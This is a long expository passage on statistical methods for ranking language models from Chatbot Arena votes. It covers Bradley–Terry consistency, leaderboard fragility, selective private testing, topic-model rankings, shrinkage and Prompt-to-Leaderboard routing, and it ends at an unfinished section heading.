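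Xing converted each pair's win rate into a logit. If one scale fits, the logits around any loop must add up to zero, because a loop from A to B to C and back to A ends at the score where it started. In the three-option example, A leads B by 0.41, B leads C by 0.41, and C trails A by 1.39, so the sum is −0.58. Xing split the logits into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, then measured the remainder's share of the total squared size, weighting each pair by its number of votes.

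In the three-option example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the majorities don't form a cycle. The cyclic share is still 4.9%, because it is above zero whenever the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps don't sum to the A-to-C gap.

Random variation creates some cyclic share even when a single scale is exactly right. To find out how much, Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with the same number of votes for each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these sets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. The real votes had a share of 4.2%, and chance alone would produce a share at least that high less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

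The single scale is therefore close but not exact. After allowing for random variation, Xing estimated that it loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This raises log loss by about 0.0009, roughly as much as forecasting 62% when the true chance is 64%. The evidence against a single scale is weaker when ties count as half wins, as in Arena's own fit (p = 0.06).

Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences more easily than others. They may pay full attention to an obvious formatting problem but little to a hidden programming error. The cyclic share exceeded chance by the most for programming prompts, at 8.1% compared with an expected 4.5%, but there were too few votes to be confident of this. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and people can also produce cyclic patterns, so the test doesn't show whether attention or taste is responsible.

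Even when preferences don't form a circle, a model that fits the votes poorly can change the order. In an example adapted from Xing's, A wins 60% of votes against both B and C, while B wins 88% against C. If all three pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their total wins. B wins 64% of its votes overall and A wins 60%, so the model puts B about 20 points ahead, although most voters prefer A to B in direct comparisons.

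### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They removed the votes with the largest contributions and fitted the scores again to check that the order had changed. This check confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

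Removing two of the 57,477 votes in the public set swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the versions lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which model was fifth.

Such losses affect a model's score more than others because they are surprising. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against evenly matched opponents, and loses once to a model it should beat 90% of the time. Deleting that loss raises its score by about an eighth of an Elo point. Two such deletions can therefore reverse a gap of about a quarter of a point, but the margin of error on a score from 5,000 votes is about 10 points. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so either could have come first by luck.

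Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result is a reason not to read too much into first place, but it doesn't mean the rest of the ranking is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues did find some leaderboards where removing a small share of the votes ended a model's position as sole leader, even after they accounted for confidence intervals.

| Source of comparisons | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
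|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (prompts with images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also included only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close together. A larger gap between MT-bench's top two models could explain much of the difference in robustness.

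Close scores also make a leaderboard more vulnerable to dishonest votes. Researchers have shown that organised voting can move models near the top. Chiang and colleagues describe a test to detect visitors whose votes differ suspiciously from the usual pattern.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this biases the ranking because a company can test many versions and publish only the best score. Among models tested from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

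The bias appears even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model and each receives 3,000 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so some copies score higher by luck. On average, the highest of 2 scores will be about 4 points too high, the highest of 10 about 10 points, and the highest of 50 about 14. With 1,000 votes each, the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

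Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their two figures are inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the calculation above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is convincing about the direction of the bias, but Arena's estimate of its size is better founded for models of equal quality.

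An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixed luck with real differences between versions. If a company tests ten different versions and releases the one that voters truly prefer, its high score is partly deserved. The company still has an advantage over a competitor that tested only one, and it may have chosen a version that suits Arena's voters at the expense of other qualities.

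Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20 points, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

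Fresh votes reduce the bias. If luck puts a model 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will halve the error on average, even if the original votes stay in the fit. After the dispute, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Companies may still test several versions, but Arena's April 2026 policy labels any model first tested in private "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release.

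Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It did criticise Meta over Llama 4, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters. More votes would not have corrected that problem, because the votes were for a different model from the one Meta had released for download. Developers who show a model on Arena before its release must now confirm in writing that they will release the same one.

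### Uneven sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues found large differences in how often models appeared. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. Arena's weights can remove the effect on average scores, but frequently shown models still get more precise scores, and their developers receive more data.

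Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because that figure left out models such as Llama, whose developers publish the trained model but not everything used to make it. With both kinds included, Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

To see whether Arena data could help developers, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an AI judge to compare their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to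 65.9%. Arena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment. The results show that Arena data can help a model answer prompts like Arena's, but not how many points the model would gain on the leaderboard.

Retiring models creates a problem that weighting can't solve. Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at those languages would get no credit for it, because nobody compares it with newer models on recent prompts.

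Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks, and shifted most prompts from one task to the other halfway through. Retiring one model before the shift produced a different final ranking than keeping all four. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena. Under its current policy, Arena publishes a list of retired models, but their scores still depend on what people asked and how they judged the answers while those models were active.

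## Topic models: what people ask and which model wins where

A pooled ranking depends on what voters ask about. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 Elo points on programming prompts and trails by 30 on all others. If 30% of prompts are about programming, B leads by about 3 points overall. If that share rises to 40%, A leads by about 6, although neither model has changed. Arena has too many prompts for anyone to read, so researchers sort them with topic models, which group texts by subject without a list of subjects in advance. They can then rank the language models within each topic.

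### From prompts to named topics

Chiang and colleagues built a topic model of Arena's prompts with BERTopic, a software package that combines several existing methods. It first turns each prompt into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. "Write a haiku about autumn" should get an embedding similar to that of "Compose a short poem about rain" and unlike that of "Why does my Python loop never end?"

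With 1,536 dimensions, most prompts are about equally far apart, which makes groups hard to detect. A method called UMAP therefore reduces each prompt's 1,536 numbers to five. It links every prompt to its nearest neighbours, most strongly to the closest ones, and then arranges the prompts in five dimensions so that strongly linked ones tend to stay together.

An algorithm called HDBSCAN then searches this arrangement for dense regions. It first measures how isolated each prompt is, for instance by the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour. It then sets the distance between two prompts to the largest of their actual distance and their two isolation values. Two prompts that are 0.2 apart count as 0.9 apart if the larger of their isolation values is 0.9. This prevents a stray prompt from joining two separate clusters. The algorithm keeps clusters that persist over a wide range of distances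 and leaves other prompts unclustered. Chiang and colleagues required at least 32 prompts in a cluster.

They named the clusters by giving GPT-4-Turbo ten prompts from each one. They also arranged the largest clusters in a hierarchy by joining the most similar clusters first and then joining the resulting groups.

The prompts formed 600 clusters, on subjects from poetry to medicine. The largest held only about 1% of the prompts, which suggests great variety but also reflects settings that allowed very small clusters. Basic Python, Python games and database queries each had their own cluster, with about 0.2% of prompts, so programming as a whole was much larger than any single cluster.

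Chiang and colleagues also tested whether the topics separated strong models from weaker ones. They took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on Python games (95% interval 83% to 99%) and 53.3% on film recommendations (36% to 70%). The gap is too large to be luck, but the judge was an AI, so the results don't show that voters would have seen the same difference.

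### What the topics contain

Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) developed the method into *Arena Explorer*, a public tool for browsing topics. They used about 52,000 English prompts from June to August 2024, after removing duplicates, and allowed clusters as small as 20 prompts. ChatGPT-4o named and described each cluster from 20 typical prompts. They then ran the same procedure on the names and descriptions to group narrow topics, such as Linux scripting, under broad ones, such as technology and programming.

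Claude models ranked above Gemini models in programming but below them in creative writing. Tang and colleagues also calculated win rates in narrower topics, and compared each model's rates only with its own in other topics because different models had faced different opponents. Claude 3.5 had its highest win rates in web development and Linux scripting, while Gemini 1.5 had its highest in business strategy and a noticeably lower one in songwriting.

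*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt, so that prompts on the same subject would be grouped together even if their wording differed. The researchers embedded the descriptions and sorted them with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres, in this case 400. GPT-5.2 proposed how to group the clusters into larger topics, and the researchers corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. This produced 53 topics in 8 broad areas.

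About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were greetings, such as "hi there", and in 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of chatbots. The two answers to a greeting often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% of all battles. Jung and colleagues attribute this to arbitrary choices. Some voters may instead have consistently preferred a warmer or shorter greeting, but only repeat votes could show this.

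### Rankings within a topic

To rank models within a topic, an analyst can fit Bradley–Terry scores to that topic's votes alone and compare the gaps between models with those in the pooled ranking. Jung and colleagues used a simpler measure, each model's win rate excluding ties. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30, a win rate of 82% (95% interval 76% to 87%). It won only about half of its votes on other subjects.

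This result came from a search through as many as 2,809 combinations of model and topic, and in a search that large some differences look impressive by luck. But the difference for minimax-m1 was more than 8 standard errors, and the largest of 2,809 chance differences would usually be less than 4. The result for a narrower topic, advanced number theory, is less secure by itself. Minimax-m1 won 92% of its votes there, a difference of 4.2 standard errors. With 400 clusters there are 21,200 combinations, and the largest chance difference among them would be about that size. The number theory result is still believable because the same model did well in mathematics generally.

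Jung and colleagues also compared each topic's model ranking with the overall ranking, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two match. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

These correlations are hard to interpret because each model has few votes in each topic. The dataset contains about 98,000 decisive votes, or roughly 70 per model in an average topic. A win rate from 70 votes has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of similar models even if the topic made no difference.

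Closely related models give better evidence that topics matter. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorted the prompts from the same period into 20 topics. When one version of a model did better in a topic than its overall score predicted, another version tended to do so too. The correlation was 0.34 higher than for unrelated models. Random errors in two models' results should not be correlated in this way, so at least some of the differences between topics are real.

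### Shrinking estimates from small topics

Suppose a model wins 14 of 20 votes in a small topic and 52% of its votes overall. Its raw win rate in the topic is 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. If its true rate were 52% in every topic, it would still win at least 14 of 20 votes about 8% of the time, or in about four of 53 topics of this size. A list of the model's best topics could therefore consist mostly of lucky results.

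Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when there are fewer votes. The analyst needs a prior, which is an assumption about how much the model's true win rate varies between topics. In this example, assume that the true rates have an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so that about two thirds of them lie between 47% and 57%. If they follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates, this assumption has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary votes, of which the model won 52:

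shrunken estimate = (14 + 52) / (20 + 100) = 55%

The 95% interval is now 46% to 64%. The model may be better than usual in this topic, but 20 votes are not enough to tell. The table shows how the estimate changes with more votes and with other priors.

| Votes won in the topic | Raw rate | True rates vary by 11 points (20 imaginary votes) | By 5 points (100 votes) | By 2 points (500 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
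| 14 of 20 | 70% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| 1,400 of 2,000 | 70% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

An analyst can estimate the prior from the data. With 20 votes per topic, luck alone would give the raw rates a standard deviation of 11.2 points. If the observed standard deviation is 12.2, subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance (149 − 125) leaves 24, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

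Jung and colleagues smoothed their win rates with the same type of model, which further complicates their rank correlations. If smoothing pulls each model's win rate on a topic towards its overall win rate, a topic with very few votes will reproduce the overall order whatever its voters prefer, so a high correlation doesn't always mean that the topic is typical.

Shrinkage also understates rare strengths. A prior worth 100 votes and centred on 50% would lower the estimate for minimax-m1 in mathematics from 82% to 70%. A true rate of 82% is almost impossible under that prior, and 168 votes only partly outweigh it. For most models, though, the shrunken estimates will predict later votes better than the raw ones.

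Even accurate topic rates may not help much in predicting individual votes. If a model's true rates vary by 5 points around 52%, knowing the topic lowers log loss from 0.692 to about 0.687, because most of the disagreement is between votes on the same topic. A topic rate is also the same for easy and hard questions. Models that predict scores for each prompt are meant to address this.

### Arena's category labels

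Arena defines its leaderboard categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, in advance instead of finding them with a topic model. A language model checks each prompt against a category's checklist, which for creative writing includes originality and emotional or artistic expression. Simpler rules identify coding prompts, for example by looking for blocks of code. A prompt can have several labels or none, whereas the topic models described above put each prompt in at most one cluster. Arena's categories also keep their definitions as new prompts arrive, while a new run of a topic model may divide the subjects differently.

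The labels contain errors. In a test, the creative-writing classifier agreed with a reference model on 96.1% of prompts. It identified 96.6% of the prompts the reference model called creative, but a third of the prompts it labelled creative were not. The share of wrong creative labels can be this high despite the overall agreement because the reference model called only about 7.5% of the prompts creative. If a model wins 60% of votes on creative prompts and 50% on others, a creative-writing leaderboard built from these labels would show about 57%.

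Changing the classifier can also make it look as if people are asking different things. LMArena reported a large drop in 2025 in the share of prompts that test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Most of the drop came from switching to a stricter classifier.

On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing, just above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In mathematics, it ranked Argon first and Fable tenth. Arena fits each leaderboard's scores separately, so the gap between two models is more informative than either score.

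| Leaderboard | Votes | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Fable's lead | Fable's expected win rate against Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text prompts | 9,241,799 | 1,502 | 1,520 | −18 | 47% |
| Creative writing | 1,508,322 | 1,525 | 1,521 | +4 | 51% |
| Mathematics | 726,401 | 1,509 | 1,537 | −28 | 46% |

The 32-point change between mathematics and creative writing may not be real. On the overall board, Arena gives a margin of about 5 points for a model with 20,000 votes and about 10 for one with 4,000. Only about 16% of those votes are in creative writing and 8% in mathematics, so the margins in those categories are wider. The margin on the 32-point change would be about 31 points if both models had 20,000 votes overall, and about 61 if they had 4,000 each.

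Arena found fairly high rank correlations between category leaderboards. Coding, mathematics and hard prompts correlated more strongly with each other than with creative writing.

### How much depends on the method

Different settings produce different topics. Tang and colleagues compared two embedding models on 10,000 prompts. One put questions about AI inside a very large programming topic, and the other gave them their own topic. Tang and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two was a matter of preference. The choice can affect a ranking, because a language model that is strong in programming but weak on questions about AI would score lower in the combined topic than in one limited to programming.

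Jung and colleagues checked whether their main pattern persisted under such changes. They repeated their procedure twice for each of six cluster counts, from 100 to 600, and compared the prompts in the topics whose rankings differed most and least from the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the extremes are stable, but the check left out the topics in between. Using more clusters also makes topics more specific but leaves fewer votes in each. With 400 clusters, each model has about nine decisive votes per cluster.

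Tang and colleagues moved unclustered prompts into the most likely cluster, which keeps every vote but makes the topics less distinct. For example, if a model wins 60% of votes on 300 typical prompts in a topic and 50% on 100 reassigned ones, its measured win rate in that topic is 57.5%. Leaving out the unclustered prompts would avoid this, but the results would no longer cover unusual questions.

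A topic can also stand in for a type of user. Jung and colleagues took the large share of programming prompts as a sign that software developers are overrepresented on Arena. If developers prefer short answers on every subject, a model that gives short answers will do well in programming, and its lead will look like programming skill. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including one for law and government, but these don't solve the problem because people other than lawyers can ask legal questions. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the person, researchers need votes from the same people on several topics. A topic profile of an individual user also requires that person's votes on several topics.

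Language causes a similar difficulty. Tang and colleagues avoided it by using only English prompts, but English accounted for just over half of the prompts in LMArena's 2025 data. Jung and colleagues' English descriptions should stop prompts from clustering by language. But if speakers of one language ask more about a topic and have different tastes, the topic's ranking will still reflect those tastes.

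Prompts within a broad topic can also differ in important ways. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry scores predicted, as if the gap between the versions were 1.24 times as large as the scores implied. Pooling different subjects into one score was a possible cause, but the effect remained when every model had a separate score in each of 20 topics, and the estimate rose to 1.46. The cause could still be differences between prompts within a topic, or the way voters compare similar answers.

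### A BERTopic study and its missing votes

In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reported 29 topics and the models voters preferred in each. They wrote that both the prompts and the votes came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023.

That dataset contains no votes. Chiang and colleagues, whose group released it, say it "lacks human preference data". *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset as conversations, each with a model name, a language tag, content-filter output and a marker for removed personal details.

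The model with the most wins in the study, gpt-4-1106-preview, also doesn't fit the dates, because OpenAI released it in November 2023, after the collection had ended. A more likely source is the set of over 55,000 conversations with votes that LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, published for a prediction competition. Bhandarkar and colleagues reported ties in 30.9% of battles, which matches the 31% in the public set of 57,477 Arena votes that Xing analysed. Their preference results are therefore probably based on real votes, but not from the dataset they name.

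The topics are plausible, and include cooking, databases, health and song lyrics. But Bhandarkar and colleagues left out about 24,000 prompts that were not assigned to a cluster. If they started with 57,477 prompts, that is at least 42% of the data. In their tests, the embedding model Tang and colleagues used for *Arena Explorer* gave less coherent topics than a smaller one, so they preferred the smaller one.

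The rankings by topic are much less reliable because the study gives no margins of error. It ranks llama2-70b-steerlm-chat first for HTML forms and mistral-7b-instruct first for aerodynamics, both narrow topics where a model may have had very few votes. A model that won its only two votes in a topic would have a raw win rate of 100% and could come first. With the prior from the earlier example, its estimated win rate would shrink to 53%.

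## Prompt-to-Leaderboard: predicting votes from the prompt

A separate ranking for every topic needs more votes than even Arena can supply. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, the database query language. About 0.6% of Arena prompts concern SQL, and a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes to rank models on SQL. Even then the ranking would be rough. If 5,000 votes cover 34 models, each model appears in about 290 of them, and its score has a margin of error of about 40 Elo points.

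Prompt-to-Leaderboard instead trains a single model, called P2L, to predict every language model's score on a given prompt. P2L can rank the language models on a question nobody has asked before.

### From a prompt to 130 scores

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next word. Frick and colleagues took small, already trained language models and replaced this layer with a new one that has 130 outputs, one for each model in their Arena data. Given a prompt, the network outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each model, and the usual formula converts the difference between any two scores into the probability that one model beats the other on that prompt.

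The pooled ranking is the special case in which the scores are the same for every prompt. The researchers trained the network by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce log loss on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, each used once. They built six versions, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

To use ties and votes that reject both answers, one version of P2L compares both models with an imaginary "bad" model whose strength is always 1. If a and b are the strengths of A and B (e raised to their scores), the chances are:

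A wins = a / (a + λb + 1)

B wins = b / (b + λa + 1)

both bad = 1 / (1 + a + b)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. For each prompt, the network predicts a λ of at least 1, and a larger λ makes ties more likely. In the following example, λ is 2, and A is 1.5 times as strong as B on both prompts.

| Prompt | Strengths of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
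| Easy | 6 and 4 | 40% | 24% | 27% | 9% |
| Hard | 0.6 and 0.4 | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would treat these prompts alike because it uses only the difference between two scores. Here the scores' level also matters, and it indicates whether a model is likely to satisfy voters at all.

### Learning a probability from single votes

Arena has almost no repeated votes on the same prompt. In a public set of the votes described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, prompts almost never recur with another pair of models. Each vote records only a winner, but P2L can still learn the probability it needs, such as 70%, because of how log loss behaves.

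Suppose the network gives the same forecast for ten different SQL prompts. Voters choose A's answer on seven of them and B's on three.

| Forecast for A | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.765 |

The loss is lowest at 70%, although no single vote contained that number. The same reasoning works for any probability. If A's true chance of winning is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when the forecast is too low, positive when it is too high, and zero only when q = p, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true chance.

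Training finds this minimum one vote at a time. After a win for A, it raises A's predicted lead in proportion to 1 − q, and after a loss it lowers the lead in proportion to q. If the forecast q is 70% and A wins seven of ten votes, the seven wins raise the lead by 0.3 each and the three losses lower it by 0.7 each. Both add up to 2.1, so the forecast doesn't change.

The argument depends on the network using the same parameters to produce the scores for every prompt. If it could set the scores for each prompt independently, the best fit to one vote would be a 100% forecast for the winner. With shared parameters, a vote on one SQL question also shifts the forecasts for similar questions, so votes on those questions act roughly as repeats of one another. Training on each vote only once also makes it harder for the network to memorise individual results.

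The network learns an average over any differences between prompts that it has missed. A might be certain to win five of the ten SQL prompts and have a 40% chance on the other five, which also gives 70% overall. With more votes, the network may learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Frick and colleagues found signs of this. As they added training data, forecasts for single prompts moved further from the ranking for the whole category.

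### Forecasts for 41,507 later comparisons

The researchers tested P2L on 41,507 comparisons it had not seen in training, between 34 widely used models. A constant guess that gives each of the four verdicts a 25% chance has a log loss of 1.39, and the pooled ranking did only slightly better. The best versions of P2L reached about 1.15, improving on the pooled ranking by several times as much as the pooled ranking improved on the constant guess. The loss fell as the number of training votes rose from 250,000 to 1.5 million, and larger networks generally did better.

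Much of what looks like random disagreement in a pooled ranking therefore depends on the prompt. But the loss covers all four verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from predicting when voters will call a tie or reject both answers. An impossible request, for example, tends to get "both bad" votes whichever models are answering. The overall loss doesn't separate this from better prediction of the winner.

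### Sending each prompt to the predicted winner

A router, which passes each prompt to one of several models, tests only how well P2L picks winners. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four P2L routers on Arena as if they were ordinary models. Each router sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score. Visitors cast 8,616 votes on the routers.

All four routers scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206 (1,364), the strongest single model available to them. The best router, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 1,389 and took first place on Arena. Its 25-point lead over Gemini-exp-1206 corresponds to winning 54% of votes between the two. Each router had about 2,150 votes, and if all four were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 8 points too high on average. The researchers attribute the 1.5-billion-parameter router's unusually high score to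 chance. The fact that all four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206 is better evidence that routing helped than the size of the largest lead.

The largest router sent 31% of mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and 14% to Gemini-exp-1206, but for creative writing it sent 2% to o1 and 37% to Gemini-exp-1206. Because a router can avoid each model's weak subjects, the best router's lead over the best single model grew from 25 to 51 points when the comparison used only each contestant's weakest category.

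Prompt-to-Leaderboard also tests routers with a limit on the average cost of an answer. Such a router can choose at random between a cheap model and an expensive one, with probabilities that maximize the expected win rate within the budget. A router choosing among seven models scored higher than single models of similar cost.

Voters can favor an answer because it is pleasant to read, so a router trained on their votes might choose attractive answers over correct ones. Prompt-to-Leaderboard tested this with LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with verifiable answers. The largest P2L router scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. At least among those models, predicting votes also helped find correct answers.

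In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, based on more than five million votes. Arena reports in *Introducing Max* that one version scored 1,500 and ranked first overall. A faster version scored 1,495 and began answering over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena's announcements don't describe how Max predicts the best model, although the first version's code name, "theta-hat", is statisticians' usual name for an estimated score and the symbol the P2L paper uses.

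Routing helps less when one model is best for most prompts. According to Arena's *Multimodal Max*, the router sent 62% of prompts with images to the same model. Sending the other 38% to other models raised the router's score by 12 points. It finished 3 points above the best single model, so it would be expected to win only 50.4% of votes against that model. Arena had set this router to favour fast answers, so a router designed only to win votes might have gained more.

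### One ranking for many prompts

P2L can be used to rank models for a set of prompts, such as the 200 questions one user has asked a chatbot. It predicts the result of every pair of models on every question. The analyst then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these predictions as if they were votes. The resulting ranking estimates the one Arena would produce if all its prompts were like this user's.

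Averaging each model's scores over the 200 questions would be simpler, but it can give a different answer. Suppose 30% of the questions are about mathematics, where A leads B by 3 logits, and 70% are about writing, where B leads A by 1 logit.

| | A's lead in logits | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (30% of questions) | 3 | 95% |
| Writing (70% of questions) | −1 | 27% |
| Average of the column | 0.2 | 47% |

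The average score puts A ahead by 35 Elo points, but the average win chance puts B ahead, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forecasts gives B a lead of 18 points. As in the earlier conflict between voters with weak and strong preferences, the results differ because making a large lead even larger adds few votes.

Averaging the win chances suits a user who wants the model that would win most often, while averaging the scores may suit one who cares how decisively each model wins. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats the two averages as separate quantities and provides estimates for both, along with other ranking rules.

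Average scores are also more sensitive to errors in the forecasts. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 90% on each of two prompts, a difference of 2.20 logits, but the network forecasts 85% on one and 95% on the other. The forecasts still average 90%, but the corresponding logits average 2.34. Frauen and colleagues point out that such errors bias the final ranking and make its usual confidence intervals unreliable when a flexible model such as a neural network supplies the forecasts.

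They correct the forecasts with actual votes. For an average win rate, they add the average difference between votes and forecasts, giving more weight to pairs that the site rarely shows. Suppose the forecasts for A average 58% over all prompts. If A won 62% of the votes on a representative sample where the forecasts averaged 60%, adding the 2-point difference to 58% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

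Combining P2L's forecasts across prompts greatly reduces the number of votes needed to rank models in a category. Frick and colleagues compared P2L's combined rankings for Chinese prompts and for mathematics with rankings fitted directly to votes in those categories. P2L came close to its best result with only 100 to 250 prompts, whereas a direct ranking needed thousands. P2L's prompts needed no votes of their own because the network had already learned from votes on similar ones. The two methods' predicted win probabilities still differed by about 0.025 for Chinese and 0.015 for mathematics, partly because of random error in the direct rankings.

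The researchers used the same procedure to look for models' weaknesses on narrow topics. P2L predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would beat an early version of GPT-4o in 69% of comparisons on arithmetic but only 47% on suspenseful horror stories. A company choosing between models would still want to check these predictions against some votes on its own prompts.

### The voter and the answers

P2L receives no information about the voter. If 60% of people choose A's answer to a prompt, P2L should learn to forecast 60%, whether the crowd is undecided or divided in the sense described earlier. A ranking based on one user's past prompts has the same limit, because it combines what that user asks about with the tastes of everyone who asked similar things. A later section estimates how much information about the user would improve the forecasts.

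Repeat votes by the same person would supply some of the missing information. Aiyer and Shao use the fact that the logit of a win chance p equals an endless sum:

logit = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

One vote from each person on each task is enough to estimate the average of the first term. Each further vote by the same person on the same task lets us estimate the average of one more term. If p is 90%, the first term is 0.8, the first five add up to 1.72, and the full sum is 2.20. P2L can treat similar prompts as repeats of one another, but it can't tell when two votes come from the same person, so it can't recover the average strength of individual preferences.

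P2L also doesn't take the answers as input. If model A usually writes better code than model B but has just made an obvious mistake, P2L will still predict that voters will prefer A. A reward model would read both answers and could detect the mistake. Ignoring the answers makes P2L faster, because it can rank 130 models before any of them answers.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of missing information. It reads the answers and scores them against criteria that the user chooses, so the ranking can differ between users. The researchers developed it after analysing more than 10,000 Arena votes on subjective and creative topics. The system needs users who can state what they want and answers from every model it ranks.

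P2L also learns any mistake that most voters share. *Meta-Router* (2025) addresses this by combining plentiful votes with a smaller number of judgements from experts or answer keys. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the method borrows from causal inference, the statistics of estimating what a treatment changes. Here the treatment is using votes in place of expert labels. The method estimates how much this changes the measured gap between two models, then removes that change. It works only where experts have an answer to check against, which rules out most questions of taste.

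### How certain a prompt's ranking can be

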